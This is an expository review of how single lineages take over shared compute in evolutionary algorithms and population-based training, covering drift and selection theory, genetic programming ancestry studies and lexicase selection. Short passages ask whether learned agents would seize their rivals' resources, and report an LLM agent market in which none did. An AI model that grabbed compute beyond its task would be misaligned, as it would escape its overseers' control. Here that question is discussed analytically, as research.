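# Takeover of shared compute by single lineages in evolutionary and population-based training

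## Lineages, shared compute and three kinds of takeover

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by working on many candidates at once. It scores every candidate, replaces some of the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, and repeats this for anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of rounds. Researchers have used such algorithms to evolve short computer programs, set the weights of neural networks and tune the settings that control how networks learn. In the related field of artificial life, researchers release self-copying programs into a simulated computer to study evolution itself.

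In many of these experiments, the descendants of a single starting candidate eventually fill the whole population and take up all the shared memory and processor time. Population geneticists have long studied the same pattern in living things. A family can take over because it was better, because it was lucky, or because its members did something to their rivals. A record of who descends from whom is usually not enough to tell which.

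### The evolutionary loop

The review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) describes evolutionary algorithms as keeping a population of solutions and improving it by selection, recombination and mutation. The population is the set of programs, networks or rules that exist at one time and compete for a limited number of places. Each round, or generation, begins by giving every member a score, often called its fitness. Selection then picks parents according to score, and copying produces their offspring. Variation changes the offspring a little, through mutation (a random edit to one copy) or recombination, also called crossover, which joins parts of two parents.

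Suppose that eight programs, A to H, attempt the same puzzle on a computer with room for exactly eight. A scores 9 points, B scores 8, and so on down to H with 2. In each round the computer deletes the two lowest scorers and copies the two highest, with a small random edit to each copy. G and H go first, and A and B then hold two places each. Say the edit to A's copy happens to help, so that it scores 10, while B's copy drops to 7.5. In the second round the top two programs are both from A's family, so both free places go to that family. If its later copies all score 9 or more, the rest follows:

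| Places held by the family of | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C and D together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E and F together | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G and H together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column adds up to eight because the number of places is fixed, so one family can gain a place only if another loses one, however good all the programs are. B's family disappears in round four even though its two programs score 8 and 7.5, which would have put both near the top at the start. A family with no members has nothing left to copy, so its loss is permanent, and the number of surviving families cannot rise unless someone adds newcomers from outside.

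### Lineages, luck and selection pressure

A lineage is one starting member together with everything copied or bred from it. Biologists often use a finer unit. *Q&A: Genetic Lineages*, by Masel, Smith and colleagues, defines a genetic lineage as all the copies of one position in the DNA that descend from a single mutation there. If the same mutation happens twice, the two sets of descendants have the same sequence there but form two lineages, because a lineage is defined by physical copying rather than likeness. Likewise, two programs with identical code belong to different lineages if they descend from different founders.

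If each child has one parent, every member of the population belongs to exactly one lineage. With crossover, a child has two parents and can belong to two lineages at once, and after enough generations several founders may each be an ancestor of the entire population. Anyone who reports a takeover in a population with crossover therefore has to state which parent they followed when tracing lineages.

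Takeover, which population geneticists call fixation, is the point at which every member of the population descends from one lineage, so that the lineage's founder is a common ancestor of them all. In standard models with a fixed number of places, the population always has a common ancestor if one looks back far enough. The review *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* explains that the number of ancestors of the present population shrinks going back in time until one remains. Takeover happens repeatedly. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, in *The process of most recent common ancestors in an evolving coalescent*, study how families continue to die out, so that a more recent common ancestor replaces the old one from time to time. In the example, A is the ancestor of all eight programs after round four, and some rounds later A's great-grandchild may become the population's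 most recent common ancestor.

A lineage can take over through drift, which is change in lineage sizes by chance alone, even when no program is better than another. If all eight programs have the same score and the computer fills each place in the next generation with a copy of a program drawn at random, the chance that it never draws a particular program is (7/8)⁸, or about 34 percent. On average, nearly three of the eight founders therefore leave no descendants after one round. If the draws continue, one founder's family will eventually hold all eight places, and by symmetry each founder has a one in eight chance of starting that family.

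Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours better-scoring members as parents or survivors. A common way to set it is the tournament, which draws a few members at random and copies the best of them (Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson, 2021, *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*). A tournament of one picks parents at random, so the population changes only by drift. A tournament of all eight copies the top scorer every time, and its family takes over in one generation. Adamski, Arabas and colleagues (2006), in *Individuals' Genealogy and the Population Diversity*, note that without mutation or crossover, selection soon fills a finite population with copies of a single member. Stronger pressure makes this happen sooner. The number of generations it takes is called the takeover time.

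A fast takeover is good if the winning family has the right answer. Convergence is premature when the population loses its variety while still well short of the best attainable solution. For example, program H, which the computer deleted in round one with 2 points, may have been the only one of the eight built on the right method, and only a few edits away from solving the puzzle. McPhee and Hopper make the same distinction in *Analysis of genetic diversity through population history*, where they treat convergence as a problem only when the search settles on a poor solution it cannot escape.

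An experimenter can also set a rule that prevents takeover. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) follows digital organisms through a long series of consecutive runs. Three founders had living descendants after each of the first two runs, and two did from the third run onward. The experiment used an explicit scheme to keep two strains alive, so this result is not evidence that rival strains coexist without intervention.

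### Shared descent, budget share and seizure

Saying that one lineage "took over the compute" can mean that all survivors share an ancestor, that the algorithm gave one family most of the budget, or that a program took resources from its rivals. People easily confuse these claims, which require quite different evidence.

McPhee and Hopper recorded 80 runs of genetic programming, a method that breeds programs in the form of branching trees of instructions. Each run had 500 programs and lasted 50 generations. They traced every final program back through its "root parent", the parent that supplies the top of the tree. In 72 of the 80 runs, all 500 lines led back to the same starting program. This shared descent doesn't by itself show that selection was the cause, because drift would also have produced a single ancestor given enough time. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, judging by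 the settings of the runs, because the algorithm drew ten programs for each tournament, which makes selection strong.

Budget share is the fraction of total compute that the training algorithm gives to one lineage. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many networks in parallel on a fixed budget. In one version of the method, a copy of a network from the top fifth of the ranking replaces a network in the bottom fifth. The processor that was training the weaker network then trains a descendant of the stronger one. Both family trees they published end with only one founder's lineage surviving.

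A lineage can end up with all the survivors after using only part of the total compute. If each place in the eight-program example uses one unit of compute per generation, the five columns of the table account for 40 units. A's family held every place at the end but had used only 21 of those units, just over half. The published trees show something similar. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that sizeable rival groups survived for a long time before the last of them vanished. A lineage can also receive most of the compute before its rivals die out. After round three, A's family was getting three quarters of the compute while B's family was still alive.

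Seizure is a program's own action that takes memory, processor time or credit from another program. The clearest early case comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, filled with small self-copying programs. The programs shared a memory of 60,000 instructions, and each had a virtual processor that ran in short turns. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, the operating system began to delete programs. Some programs lost their own copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead; Ray called them parasites. Later, a program appeared that differed from the original ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the program's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of that program. Ray called it a hyper-parasite.

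Of the three kinds of takeover, only seizure is something the program does. The hyper-parasite contains instructions that redirect the other program's processor. A network that Jaderberg and colleagues trained to play an Atari game has no such instructions. It chooses moves in the game, and separate code, which it can neither read nor alter, compares scores and copies weights. Good play leads to more processor time only because the experimenters set that rule. If they replaced the bottom tenth of the networks instead of the bottom fifth, takeover would probably slow down without any change in what the networks do. Shared descent doesn't even require differences in performance, since it can happen by luck among equally good programs.

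Tierra also shows that shared descent is weak evidence of seizure. Ray began each evolutionary run with a single program, so all programs in a run shared a founder long before any parasite or hyper-parasite existed.

### Variety of code, of behaviour and of ancestry

A takeover only sometimes reduces a population's variety. A population can vary in its code (how different the programs' texts are), in its behaviour (how differently the programs act on the same tests) and in its ancestry (how distantly the programs are related), and these do not rise and fall together.

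The best-known measure of variety in ancestry is phylogenetic diversity, which *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) defines as the total length of the branches that connect a chosen set of species to the root of their family tree. Other measures use the average number of steps along the tree between living types. Biologists usually have to infer the tree, but a simulation can record it exactly, which *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) counts as a major strength of such experiments.

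Code can become varied again after a takeover. Adamski and colleagues calculated how far two strings of bits diverge after they split from a common ancestor. If each bit flips with probability p in every generation, and the ancestor lived k generations ago, then 2k rounds of mutation separate the two strings, and any given bit differs between them with probability

½ × [1 − (1 − 2p)²ᵏ].

For p = 0.005 and k = 17, about the average age of a common ancestor in one set of their runs with 50 members, this is roughly 14 percent. As k grows, the value approaches one half, the expected value for two unrelated random strings. The calculation doesn't give the ancestor's age, so they had to estimate it from recorded runs. Even then, the predictions were only approximate. For 50 members at the same mutation rate, they expected pairs to differ by 7.5 bits on average and observed 6.5.

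Programs with different code may still do the same thing. McPhee and Hopper give two reasons: the order of the inputs to an operation such as addition makes no difference, and programs pick up code that has no effect. Conversely, a tiny edit can change behaviour completely. In Tierra, one flipped bit made the 80-instruction ancestor produce a 45-instruction parasite. After 2.56 billion executed instructions, one of Ray's runs had generated programs of 1,180 different sizes, all from that one ancestor.

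McPhee and Hopper explain that a series of crossover swaps can remove every piece that an ancestor contributed, leaving a descendant that shares no code with it.

Hernandez and colleagues use two small imaginary populations to show how variety in behaviour can differ from variety in ancestry. The first has five behaviours, but its members are closely related, on average two steps apart on the family tree. The second has only two behaviours, but its members are on average six steps apart, because distant branches arrived at the same behaviour separately. The team then ran five selection methods on five kinds of problem and found no consistent correlation between the two sorts of variety. In some cases the correlation was negative.

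It is less settled which sort of variety matters for finding good solutions. Past variety of ancestry predicted later scores better than past variety of behaviour on a problem designed to test exploration, under the three selection methods designed to maintain variety. On the other four problems, both were much weaker predictors. A wide family tree is therefore a reasonable but not certain sign that a search still has options.

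### The question about learned agents

Much of modern AI comes from training a single network by gradient descent. As *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's objective, and the training program then adjusts the weights to improve that objective. Breeding a population doesn't require this calculation. The algorithm makes variants, scores each one as a whole and copies the better ones, so variants compete for places in the population and can lose them.

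When one lineage takes over a bred population, shared descent and budget share do not by themselves show whether learned agents, however trained, will take computing resources from others when they have the chance, because the networks in these populations often had no means of taking anything. The programs in Tierra did have the means, but they could succeed only by leaving copies, and most learned agents train on some other task.

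Recent work has put learned networks in a setting closer to Ray's. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) places cells on a 100 by 100 grid, each with its own small neural network that chooses among 11 actions. Cells feed, move and reproduce, and combat transfers energy from one to another. Across 18 training runs, the versions that included reinforcement learning (learning from reward during a cell's lifetime) reached higher training scores than the version that used evolution alone. When Ge and Cheng froze the networks and set six kinds against each other, the winner depended on which saved networks were used and on the starting conditions. However, combat is part of the rules and a cell that runs out of energy dies, so these results don't settle the open question of whether an agent would try to take its neighbours' resources when its task neither requires this nor rewards it directly.

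## How quickly one lineage takes over in theory, by luck and by selection

Chance alone eventually leaves a population with one surviving lineage, and selection usually does so much sooner. Population geneticists have calculated how long each takes in simple models, and these times provide a baseline for judging the takeovers that researchers record in real runs.

### How long drift takes

The Wright-Fisher model, which dates from the 1930s, has a population of N members. In each generation, N new members replace the old ones, and each copies a parent chosen at random, regardless of quality. While two or more lineages remain, there is always some chance that one of them leaves no copies, so the number of lineages falls until one is left.

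The time this takes is easier to calculate backwards. Pick two living members and trace their ancestors. Whichever parent the first one has, the second has the same parent with probability 1/N, so the two lines of descent take N generations on average to meet. With n lines there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could meet, and *Population genetics of identity by descent* (2014) gives the average wait for the next merger as 2N/[n(n − 1)] generations. Adding up the waits, from N lines down to the last two, gives

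2N × [1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/((N − 1)×N)] = 2N × (1 − 1/N) = 2(N − 1).

The sum treats mergers as happening one pair at a time, which is a good approximation except in the first few generations back. It also gives the time for one founder's descendants to take over, because everyone descends from one founder after t generations exactly when all their lines merge within t generations back. A population of 100 therefore needs about 198 generations. The last merger, when only two founding families are left, takes about half of that time.

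Individual runs vary widely around this average. *Evolution of the most recent common ancestor of a population* (Simon and Derrida) gives a variance of about 1.16N², or a standard deviation of 108 generations for 100 members. Brunet and Derrida (2012) simulated a tree for 100 members in *Genealogies in simple models of evolution*, and the common ancestor lived 125 generations back. Once a population has a common ancestor, a more recent one replaces it every N generations on average.

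In the Moran model, one member reproduces and one dies at each step, and N steps count as a generation. As *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* explains, two lines merge in a step only if one belongs to the parent and the other to its new offspring. The chance of that is about 2/N², so two lines take about N²/2 steps to merge, or N/2 generations. A full takeover then takes about N generations, half as many as in the Wright-Fisher model. Drift is stronger in the Moran model because lifespans also vary by chance, which makes the number of offspring per member more uneven.

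Many training methods fall between these two models because they replace part of the population in each round. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each round replaces a random fraction ρ of the members with copies of random parents, the common ancestor lies on average 2(N − 1)/[ρ(2 − ρ)] rounds back.

### How selection changes the odds and the speed

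Suppose one member of a Moran population reproduces at r times the rate of the others, and its descendants inherit the advantage. The probability that its lineage takes over, which Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time*, call the fixation probability, is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

For r = 1.1 and N = 100, the numerator is 0.0909 and the denominator is 0.99993, so the chance of takeover is about 9 percent, compared with 1 percent for a member with no advantage. A lineage that is 10 percent better than all its rivals therefore still dies out about 91 percent of the time, usually while it has only a few members.

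When such a lineage wins, Tkadlec and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly [(r + 1)/(r − 1)] × ln N generations in large populations. With r = 2 and N = 100, that is about 14 generations, compared with 98 for a lineage that wins without any advantage. The approximation is too rough for r = 1.1 in a population this small, but adding up the expected waiting times at each lineage size gives about 56 generations. That is well within the normal spread of takeover times under drift, so an observer could infer very little from a single takeover at that speed about whether the winner was better.

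Evolutionary algorithms often select much harder than this. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, work out what happens under tournament selection with s members in each tournament. They start with a single best member among n and leave out mutation and crossover. A place in the next generation goes to an inferior member only if all s members of the tournament are inferior. If the inferior share of the population is Q now, it will therefore be Qˢ in the next generation. It starts at 1 − 1/n, and Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when it has fallen to 1/n. The number of generations this takes is approximately

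(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

For n = 500 and s = 10, the settings of McPhee and Hopper's genetic programming runs, the takeover time is (6.21 + 1.83)/2.30, or about 3.5 generations. On average, the best member has 10 copies after one generation, 91 after two and 432 after three.

Goldberg and Deb's formulas give very different times for other ways of choosing parents. The Genitor algorithm in the table below adds one offspring at a time and always deletes the worst member.

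| How the algorithm chooses parents (500 members) | Generations to takeover |
|---|---|
| In proportion to score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 3,100 |
| At random (drift, Wright-Fisher) | about 1,000 |
| Best of two | 11.6 |
| Best of ten | 3.5 |
| Genitor, with the strongest linear preference for high ranks | 3.1 |

The first figure is longer than the time drift would take. When parents reproduce in proportion to score, selection is slow to separate the top few members because their scores are nearly equal, so in practice chance would usually decide between them first. Goldberg and Deb, whose equations follow averages and leave out chance, warn that drift is easy to underestimate.

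Chance can also eliminate the best member at the start. In a population of 500 with tournaments of two, the algorithm makes 1,000 draws per generation, and the probability that none of them picks the best member is (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent. Rudolph, a computer scientist at the University of Dortmund, therefore calculates both how likely takeover is and how long it takes under several rules that do not replace a whole generation at once.

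### Fast takeover without a better founder

In real runs, mutation keeps producing new improvements. Brunet and Derrida review models in which each offspring inherits its parent's score plus a random change, and only the highest-scoring offspring survive. In their example with 100 members, the common ancestor lived 10 generations back, compared with 125 in the tree without selection. In another version, each member descends from the better of two randomly chosen candidates, as in a tournament of two. The average time for two lineages to reach a common ancestor, tracing backward, then seems to grow as the cube of ln N, where N is the population size.

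Neher and Hallatschek (2012), in *Genealogies of rapidly adapting populations*, simulated a similar process and recorded each member's parent. They found that a random living member usually has average fitness, but its ancestors were among the fittest members of their time. Traced backward, lines of descent therefore lead to the same small group and soon meet there, often several at nearly the same moment. The time they take to meet grows even more slowly with population size, as the cube root of a logarithm.

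In all of these models, one lineage can take over even when all members begin equal. The lineage that wins is then the one whose descendants happened to get the most useful mutations. A fast takeover is good evidence that inherited differences in success mattered at some point in the run, but it doesn't show that the winning founder was the best of the original candidates.

The formulas also show that a larger population delays takeover by drift much more than takeover by selection. Increasing the population from 100 members to 10,000 makes takeover by drift take a hundred times as long, but under selection by tournaments of two, it raises Goldberg and Deb's takeover time only from about 9 generations to 16.

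### A worked example with 45 workers

In a hypothetical run, 45 workers each train one neural network. After every round, the training program ranks the networks and replaces the bottom nine with copies of random members of the top nine, the same proportions as in Jaderberg and colleagues' population-based training.

Suppose first that one network and all its descendants always rank above everyone else. In the first round the lineage holds one of the top nine places, so on average one of the nine new copies comes from it and its size doubles. It doubles again in each of the next three rounds. After that it holds all nine top places and gains nine workers per round:

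1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 25 → 34 → 43 → 45.

The lineage fills the population in about eight rounds. Luck in the early draws can change this a little, but the lineage needs at least five rounds because it gains at most nine workers per round.

Now suppose that the rankings are pure noise, drawn afresh each round. After a round there are 45 × 44/2 = 990 pairs of workers. Each of the nine new copies forms one pair with its own parent, which is still in the population, and that makes 9 pairs. The nine copies also form 36 pairs among themselves, and two copies share a parent one time in nine, which adds 4 pairs on average. The chance that a random pair merges when traced back one round is therefore 13/990, so two lines take about 76 rounds to meet. For all 45, the earlier sum gives

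2 × (1 − 1/45) × 76 ≈ 149 rounds.

The estimate of about 150 rounds depends on two assumptions. The first is that lines merge one pair at a time. This is wrong for the first few rounds back, when several merge at once, but those rounds make up little of the total. The second is that a worker's rank doesn't depend on its previous rank or on its parent's.

As a check, the formula from Alexandre and colleagues gives 2 × 44/(0.2 × 1.8), or about 244 rounds, when a fifth of the workers are replaced each round. This is longer than in the worker example because in their model any member can be a parent or be replaced. In the worker example, only nine workers can be parents in a given round and all nine are safe from deletion, which makes reproduction more uneven and drift faster.

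The second assumption is less likely to hold for real networks. A copied network starts with its parent's weights, so it will probably rank close to its parent for some time. A network that does well once by luck could then spread for several rounds before its advantage fades, so real takeovers by luck would probably take fewer than 150 rounds. How many fewer depends on how long a good rank lasts.

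### What slows or prevents takeover

Mutation doesn't slow a takeover by drift, because a mutated copy still belongs to its parent's lineage. Under selection, mutation can slow a takeover by giving a losing lineage a better member. When mutations are frequent, several improved lineages spread at the same time and compete, which biologists call clonal interference. *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2021) describes this as normal at high mutation rates.

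Mutation may also restore variety too slowly to help. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) notes that a population can lose variety much faster than it regains it, and that each improvement in score reduces variety as it spreads. *SPEA2+* (2026) proves an extreme case for a test problem with two best solutions. If the population is much smaller than the square root of the string length, copies of whichever solution the algorithm finds first fill the population. The algorithm then takes exponentially long to find the other one, unless it deletes duplicates.

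A changing environment slows takeover if it reverses the ranking before the leading lineage has taken over. The lineage with the best score today may then lose to one that does better on average. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves a version of this for growth without chance events. If one group's growth factor per step stays above some number b in the long run, and its rival's stays below a smaller number a, the rival's share is eventually at most 1/[1 + (b/a)ᵗ] after t steps, which tends to zero. For example, if two groups start at the same size and one grows 2 percent per step while the other grows 1 percent, the first is almost a thousand times larger after 700 steps.

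If growth rates keep fluctuating, the same theory allows a group to nearly fill the population repeatedly. In a finite population, the rival might die out during the first such episode, because a lineage needs at least one member to survive. Not all change delays takeover. In Neher and Hallatschek's model, the environment steadily worsens, so improvements are always possible and selection never stops.

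Takeover can stall for a very long time when a lineage does worse as it becomes more common, for instance because its members use up the same resource. *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) reports that in models of competing species, a moderately better mutant often coexists with its parent type instead of replacing it. The expected time until one of them disappears is then exponentially long. An algorithm that ranks all members of the population on one fixed score lacks this effect unless its designers add it.

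When recombination gives each child two parents, a common ancestor appears much sooner, but the population no longer descends from that ancestor alone. Brunet and Derrida review the statistician Joseph Chang's result that, under random mating in a population of N, some member is an ancestor of everyone after about log₂ N generations. For 500 members that is 9 generations, compared with about 1,000 when each child has one parent. After about 16 generations, roughly 80 percent of the original members are ancestors of everyone alive, and the other 20 percent have no living descendants.

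Individuals share so many ancestors that having one in common is almost no evidence of which lineage took over. *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (2008) points out that the most recent shared ancestor may have passed no genes to anyone alive, and that the common ancestor of a single gene is usually far older. If researchers trace only one designated parent per child, as McPhee and Hopper did, the drift time of about 2N generations applies again.

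Limited mixing usually delays takeover because a lineage can spread only to places its members can reach. Brunet and Derrida report that if members sit in a ring and copy only near neighbours, the time for two lines to meet under drift grows with N² instead of N. In a population split into groups, takeover can proceed one group at a time. *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations* (2025) estimates that this happens with 16 groups of 100 and a 10 percent advantage if the migration rate is at most 0.01. Algorithm designers use the same idea in island models, which divide a population into groups that seldom exchange members.

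The arrangement also affects which lineages win. Tkadlec and colleagues (2019) analyzed a star, in which one central place exchanges offspring with all the others, which have no links among themselves. In a large star, a mutant with r = 1.1 takes over about 17 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in a well-mixed population, but the process needs on the order of N ln N generations instead of ln N. But Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, found small networks in which removing links made takeover faster.

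### When a single ancestor is evidence of selection

A shared ancestor is evidence of selection only if it appears much sooner than drift would produce one. The distribution Simon and Derrida derive gives a rough threshold of 0.8N generations for a well-mixed Wright-Fisher population with one parent per child. Chance alone lets a single lineage take over that quickly only about one time in twenty. For 500 members the threshold is 400 generations, so the takeovers McPhee and Hopper recorded within 50 generations can't plausibly be luck. For the 45 workers it is about 60 rounds, so a takeover in eight rounds would be clear evidence of selection, while one that took 100 rounds would be ordinary under drift.

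Averages over many generations and runs can reveal selection too weak to detect from a single takeover. In the 50-member runs by Adamski and colleagues, the most recent common ancestor of two random members was about 17 generations back on average, compared with 50 expected from drift alone. They chose parents in proportion to score, so even this comparatively gentle form of selection made common ancestors about three times as recent as drift would.

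A single common ancestor at the end of a long run is not evidence of selection, because drift alone can produce one. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* includes a drift control that uses tournaments of one. The population has 32,768 members, and the full runs last 262,144 generations, four times as long as drift takes on average to leave a single common ancestor. Even the control population would almost certainly have one by then. The study also found that selection pressure, spatial structure and ecology each leave characteristic marks on the shape of the family trees, but that researchers still need better methods to tell these marks apart.

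## Ancestry records from genetic programming

In genetic programming, researchers can trace which programs descend from which and where each piece of a surviving program's code came from. McPhee and Hopper did both in 80 runs. In most runs, the whole final population had a single founding program as its root ancestor, although about six founders had supplied the surviving code.

### How crossover mixes code

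A tree-based program has an operation at the top, called the root, and branches below it. In (x × x) + 3, the root is the addition, one branch is x × x, and the other is 3. Every operation, variable and number is a node. Subtree crossover picks a node in each of two parent programs and replaces the branch starting at the chosen node in one parent with a copy of the branch from the other.

Suppose the other parent is (x − 1) × 2, and crossover replaces the 3 with the branch (x − 1). The child is (x × x) + (x − 1). It belongs to the lineage of the first parent, which supplied the root, but three of its seven nodes come from the second.

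McPhee and Hopper tracked these pieces by giving each node in the starting population two labels. One stays the same through every copy, so two nodes that share it descend from the same original node. The other changes whenever crossover alters something beneath the node. In the example, only the addition node gets a new second label, because the branch below it has changed.

### Tracing every node

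McPhee and Hopper made 20 runs on each of four problems. In MAX, a program must produce the largest number it can from additions, multiplications and the constant 0.5, in a tree of limited depth. In sequence induction and quartic regression, the program is a formula that must fit a set of numbers. In the artificial ant problem, a program has a limited number of moves to steer a simulated ant along an irregular trail of food.

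| Problem | Runs with one root ancestor (of 20) | Founders that supplied surviving code (average, of 500) | Original nodes with surviving copies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 20 | 5.1 | 27 |
| Sequence induction | 20 | 7.8 | 34 |
| Artificial ant | 18 | 5.1 | 18 |
| Quartic regression | 14 | 6.4 | 17 |

Less than 1 percent of the estimated 3,128 nodes in the starting populations left copies. In one run of the ant problem, a single founder supplied every node in the final population. That founder's code included every instruction the problem allows, so crossover could in principle have built any program from it, but the run never found an optimal solution.

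Only 15 of the 80 runs found a solution, which is why McPhee and Hopper consider most of the convergence premature. But 8 of those 15 were on MAX, where every run had a single root ancestor and nearly all final programs shared its top four levels. MAX was by far the easiest problem, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether convergence helped or hurt.

### Selection, hitchhiking and drift

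The algorithm created the shared root ancestor around generation 16 on average. The ancestor's descendants took over the population later, at some point before the runs ended at generation 50. Drift would take far longer, about 500 generations in the Moran model, which is the closest match because these runs replaced programs one at a time.

Selection may have had much less effect later in the runs. By the end, the common ancestor was about 34 generations old. With tournaments of ten, a clearly better program can take over in about four generations, so a steady supply of better programs would have kept producing newer common ancestors. A likely reason is that most programs had similar scores later in the runs, which would make further takeovers almost as slow as drift. McPhee and Hopper similarly suggest that scores level off because variety has run out, but they did not test this.

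The loss of code has two proposed causes. One is hitchhiking, in which poor code spreads because it belongs to a program that is good overall. For example, a MAX program with many multiplications near its root will do well early on, and if it also has one badly placed addition, its descendants inherit that too. The other cause is drift among interchangeable pieces. Two quartic runs began with well over 1,000 copies of the variable x and ended with descendants of only five of them.

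The experiment's design contributed to these losses. The runs had no mutation, so a node that disappeared could never return. McPhee and Hopper expected mutation to change many of the results, though they doubted that replacing whole branches at random would often improve the shared code near the root. They also kept the tournament size at ten, so the runs don't show how much variety would survive under weaker selection. Population size seems to matter less. In five quartic runs with 1,000 programs, an average of nine founders contributed code, a smaller fraction of the initial population than in runs with 500.

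Burlacu, Affenzeller and Kommenda (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Genetic Operations in Symbolic Regression*, also traced branches back through their ancestors and found that only a small fraction of ancestors were responsible for the best solutions.

### A comparison without selection

McPhee and Hopper had no control runs with random parents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with language models that included such a control. Each run gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

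In one market, agents paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced but were not charged for wrong answers. Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control runs, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and any agent could be a parent.

In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, but none of the 10 control runs, all the final agents descended from one founder. Both conditions replaced about two agents per round, so the difference didn't come from faster turnover. The formula from Alexandre and colleagues gives a drift time of about 200 rounds at this rate. Limiting parents to a top five with randomly changing membership would shorten it only to about 165 rounds.

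A third set of runs fined agents for wrong answers instead of charging for tokens. On average, 5.1 founding lineages survived in these runs and 6.7 in the control runs, even though the control runs replaced more than twice as many agents.

No agent seized compute in any of these takeovers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they could not plan against their rivals.

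Ancestry is easy to track in a population of twenty agents. Most digital evolution platforms record parents and offspring directly, according to *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis* (2025). Larger experiments may not have room for full records. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) describes work on a wafer-scale chip, where memory used for records leaves less for the population. The programs in that work carry inherited markers, modelled on DNA barcodes, that let researchers estimate the family tree afterwards. The method is mainly for populations without crossover.

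In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), every program starts with a label for one of 32 niches, each with its own task. The label can change when the program receives code from a neighbour with a working solution, so it may identify a recent donor instead of the original ancestor.

### Whether losing lineages does harm

Losing lineages quickly can be a sign that a search is working. Gustafson (2004), in *An Analysis of Diversity in Genetic Programming*, explains this with a simplified tournament of size T, in which only the best 1/T of a population of N programs can become parents. If children always score the same as their parents, the same lineages keep the top scores, and at most N/Tᵍ lineages remain after g generations. For 500 programs and tournaments of ten, that means 50 lineages, then 5, then 1. If children's scores are unrelated to their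 parents', the top-scoring lineages keep changing and more of them survive.

Takeover is fastest on problems where child programs score similarly to their parents. These problems are also easier to search, because small edits to a good program tend to produce another good program. But takeover reduces variety, which can leave the search stuck later.

Gustafson tested whether keeping more lineages would help. His method filled each tournament by choosing a random lineage and then a random member of it, so a lineage of two programs entered as often as a lineage of two hundred. He tried this on the ant problem, parity (deciding whether a row of binary inputs contains an even number of ones) and a curve-fitting problem called Binomial-3.

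| Problem | Error, ordinary tournaments | Error, lineage selection | Nodes per program, ordinary | Nodes per program, lineage selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial ant | 15.1 | 10.9 | 79 | 62 |
| Parity | 6.7 | 9.0 | 124 | 83 |
| Binomial-3 | 0.65 | 1.43 | 57 | 34 |

Lineage selection made the programs' code more varied on all three problems, but it significantly increased the error on parity and Binomial-3. The improvement on the ant problem was not statistically significant. Gustafson suggests that the ant problem has many misleading partial solutions, so searching in several places at once helps. Parity seems to benefit more from repeated small improvements to one good program, which is easier once the population has converged.

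Gustafson's earlier experiments, which did not use lineage selection, were consistent with this. Better scores tended to occur in populations with more similar code but more varied scores. He warns that these correlations do not show that either kind of variety causes good or bad results.

### Lexicase selection

A tournament usually compares programs by their total error over all tests. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, looks at one test at a time. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes how it chooses a parent:

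1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the tests into a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first test.
3. Among those that remain, keep only the best on the next test, and so on.
4. Stop when one program is left. If the tests run out first, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

The algorithm shuffles the tests again for each new parent. For example, suppose that three programs have these errors:

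| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If test 1 comes first, only A and B survive. B then wins if test 2 is next, and A wins if test 3 is next. If test 2 comes first, B wins immediately, and if test 3 comes first, A does. A and B each win in three of the six possible orders. C never wins, although it has the lowest total error and would win any tournament it entered.

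Exact comparisons can be too strict when errors are continuous numbers. A variant called epsilon-lexicase therefore keeps every program whose error is within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 1, C would survive every test in the example and win in all six orders.

Lexicase selection has since spread beyond genetic programming. *MGPO* (2026) includes a version for reinforcement learning in protein design that uses each part of the reward and a measure of novelty as the tests.

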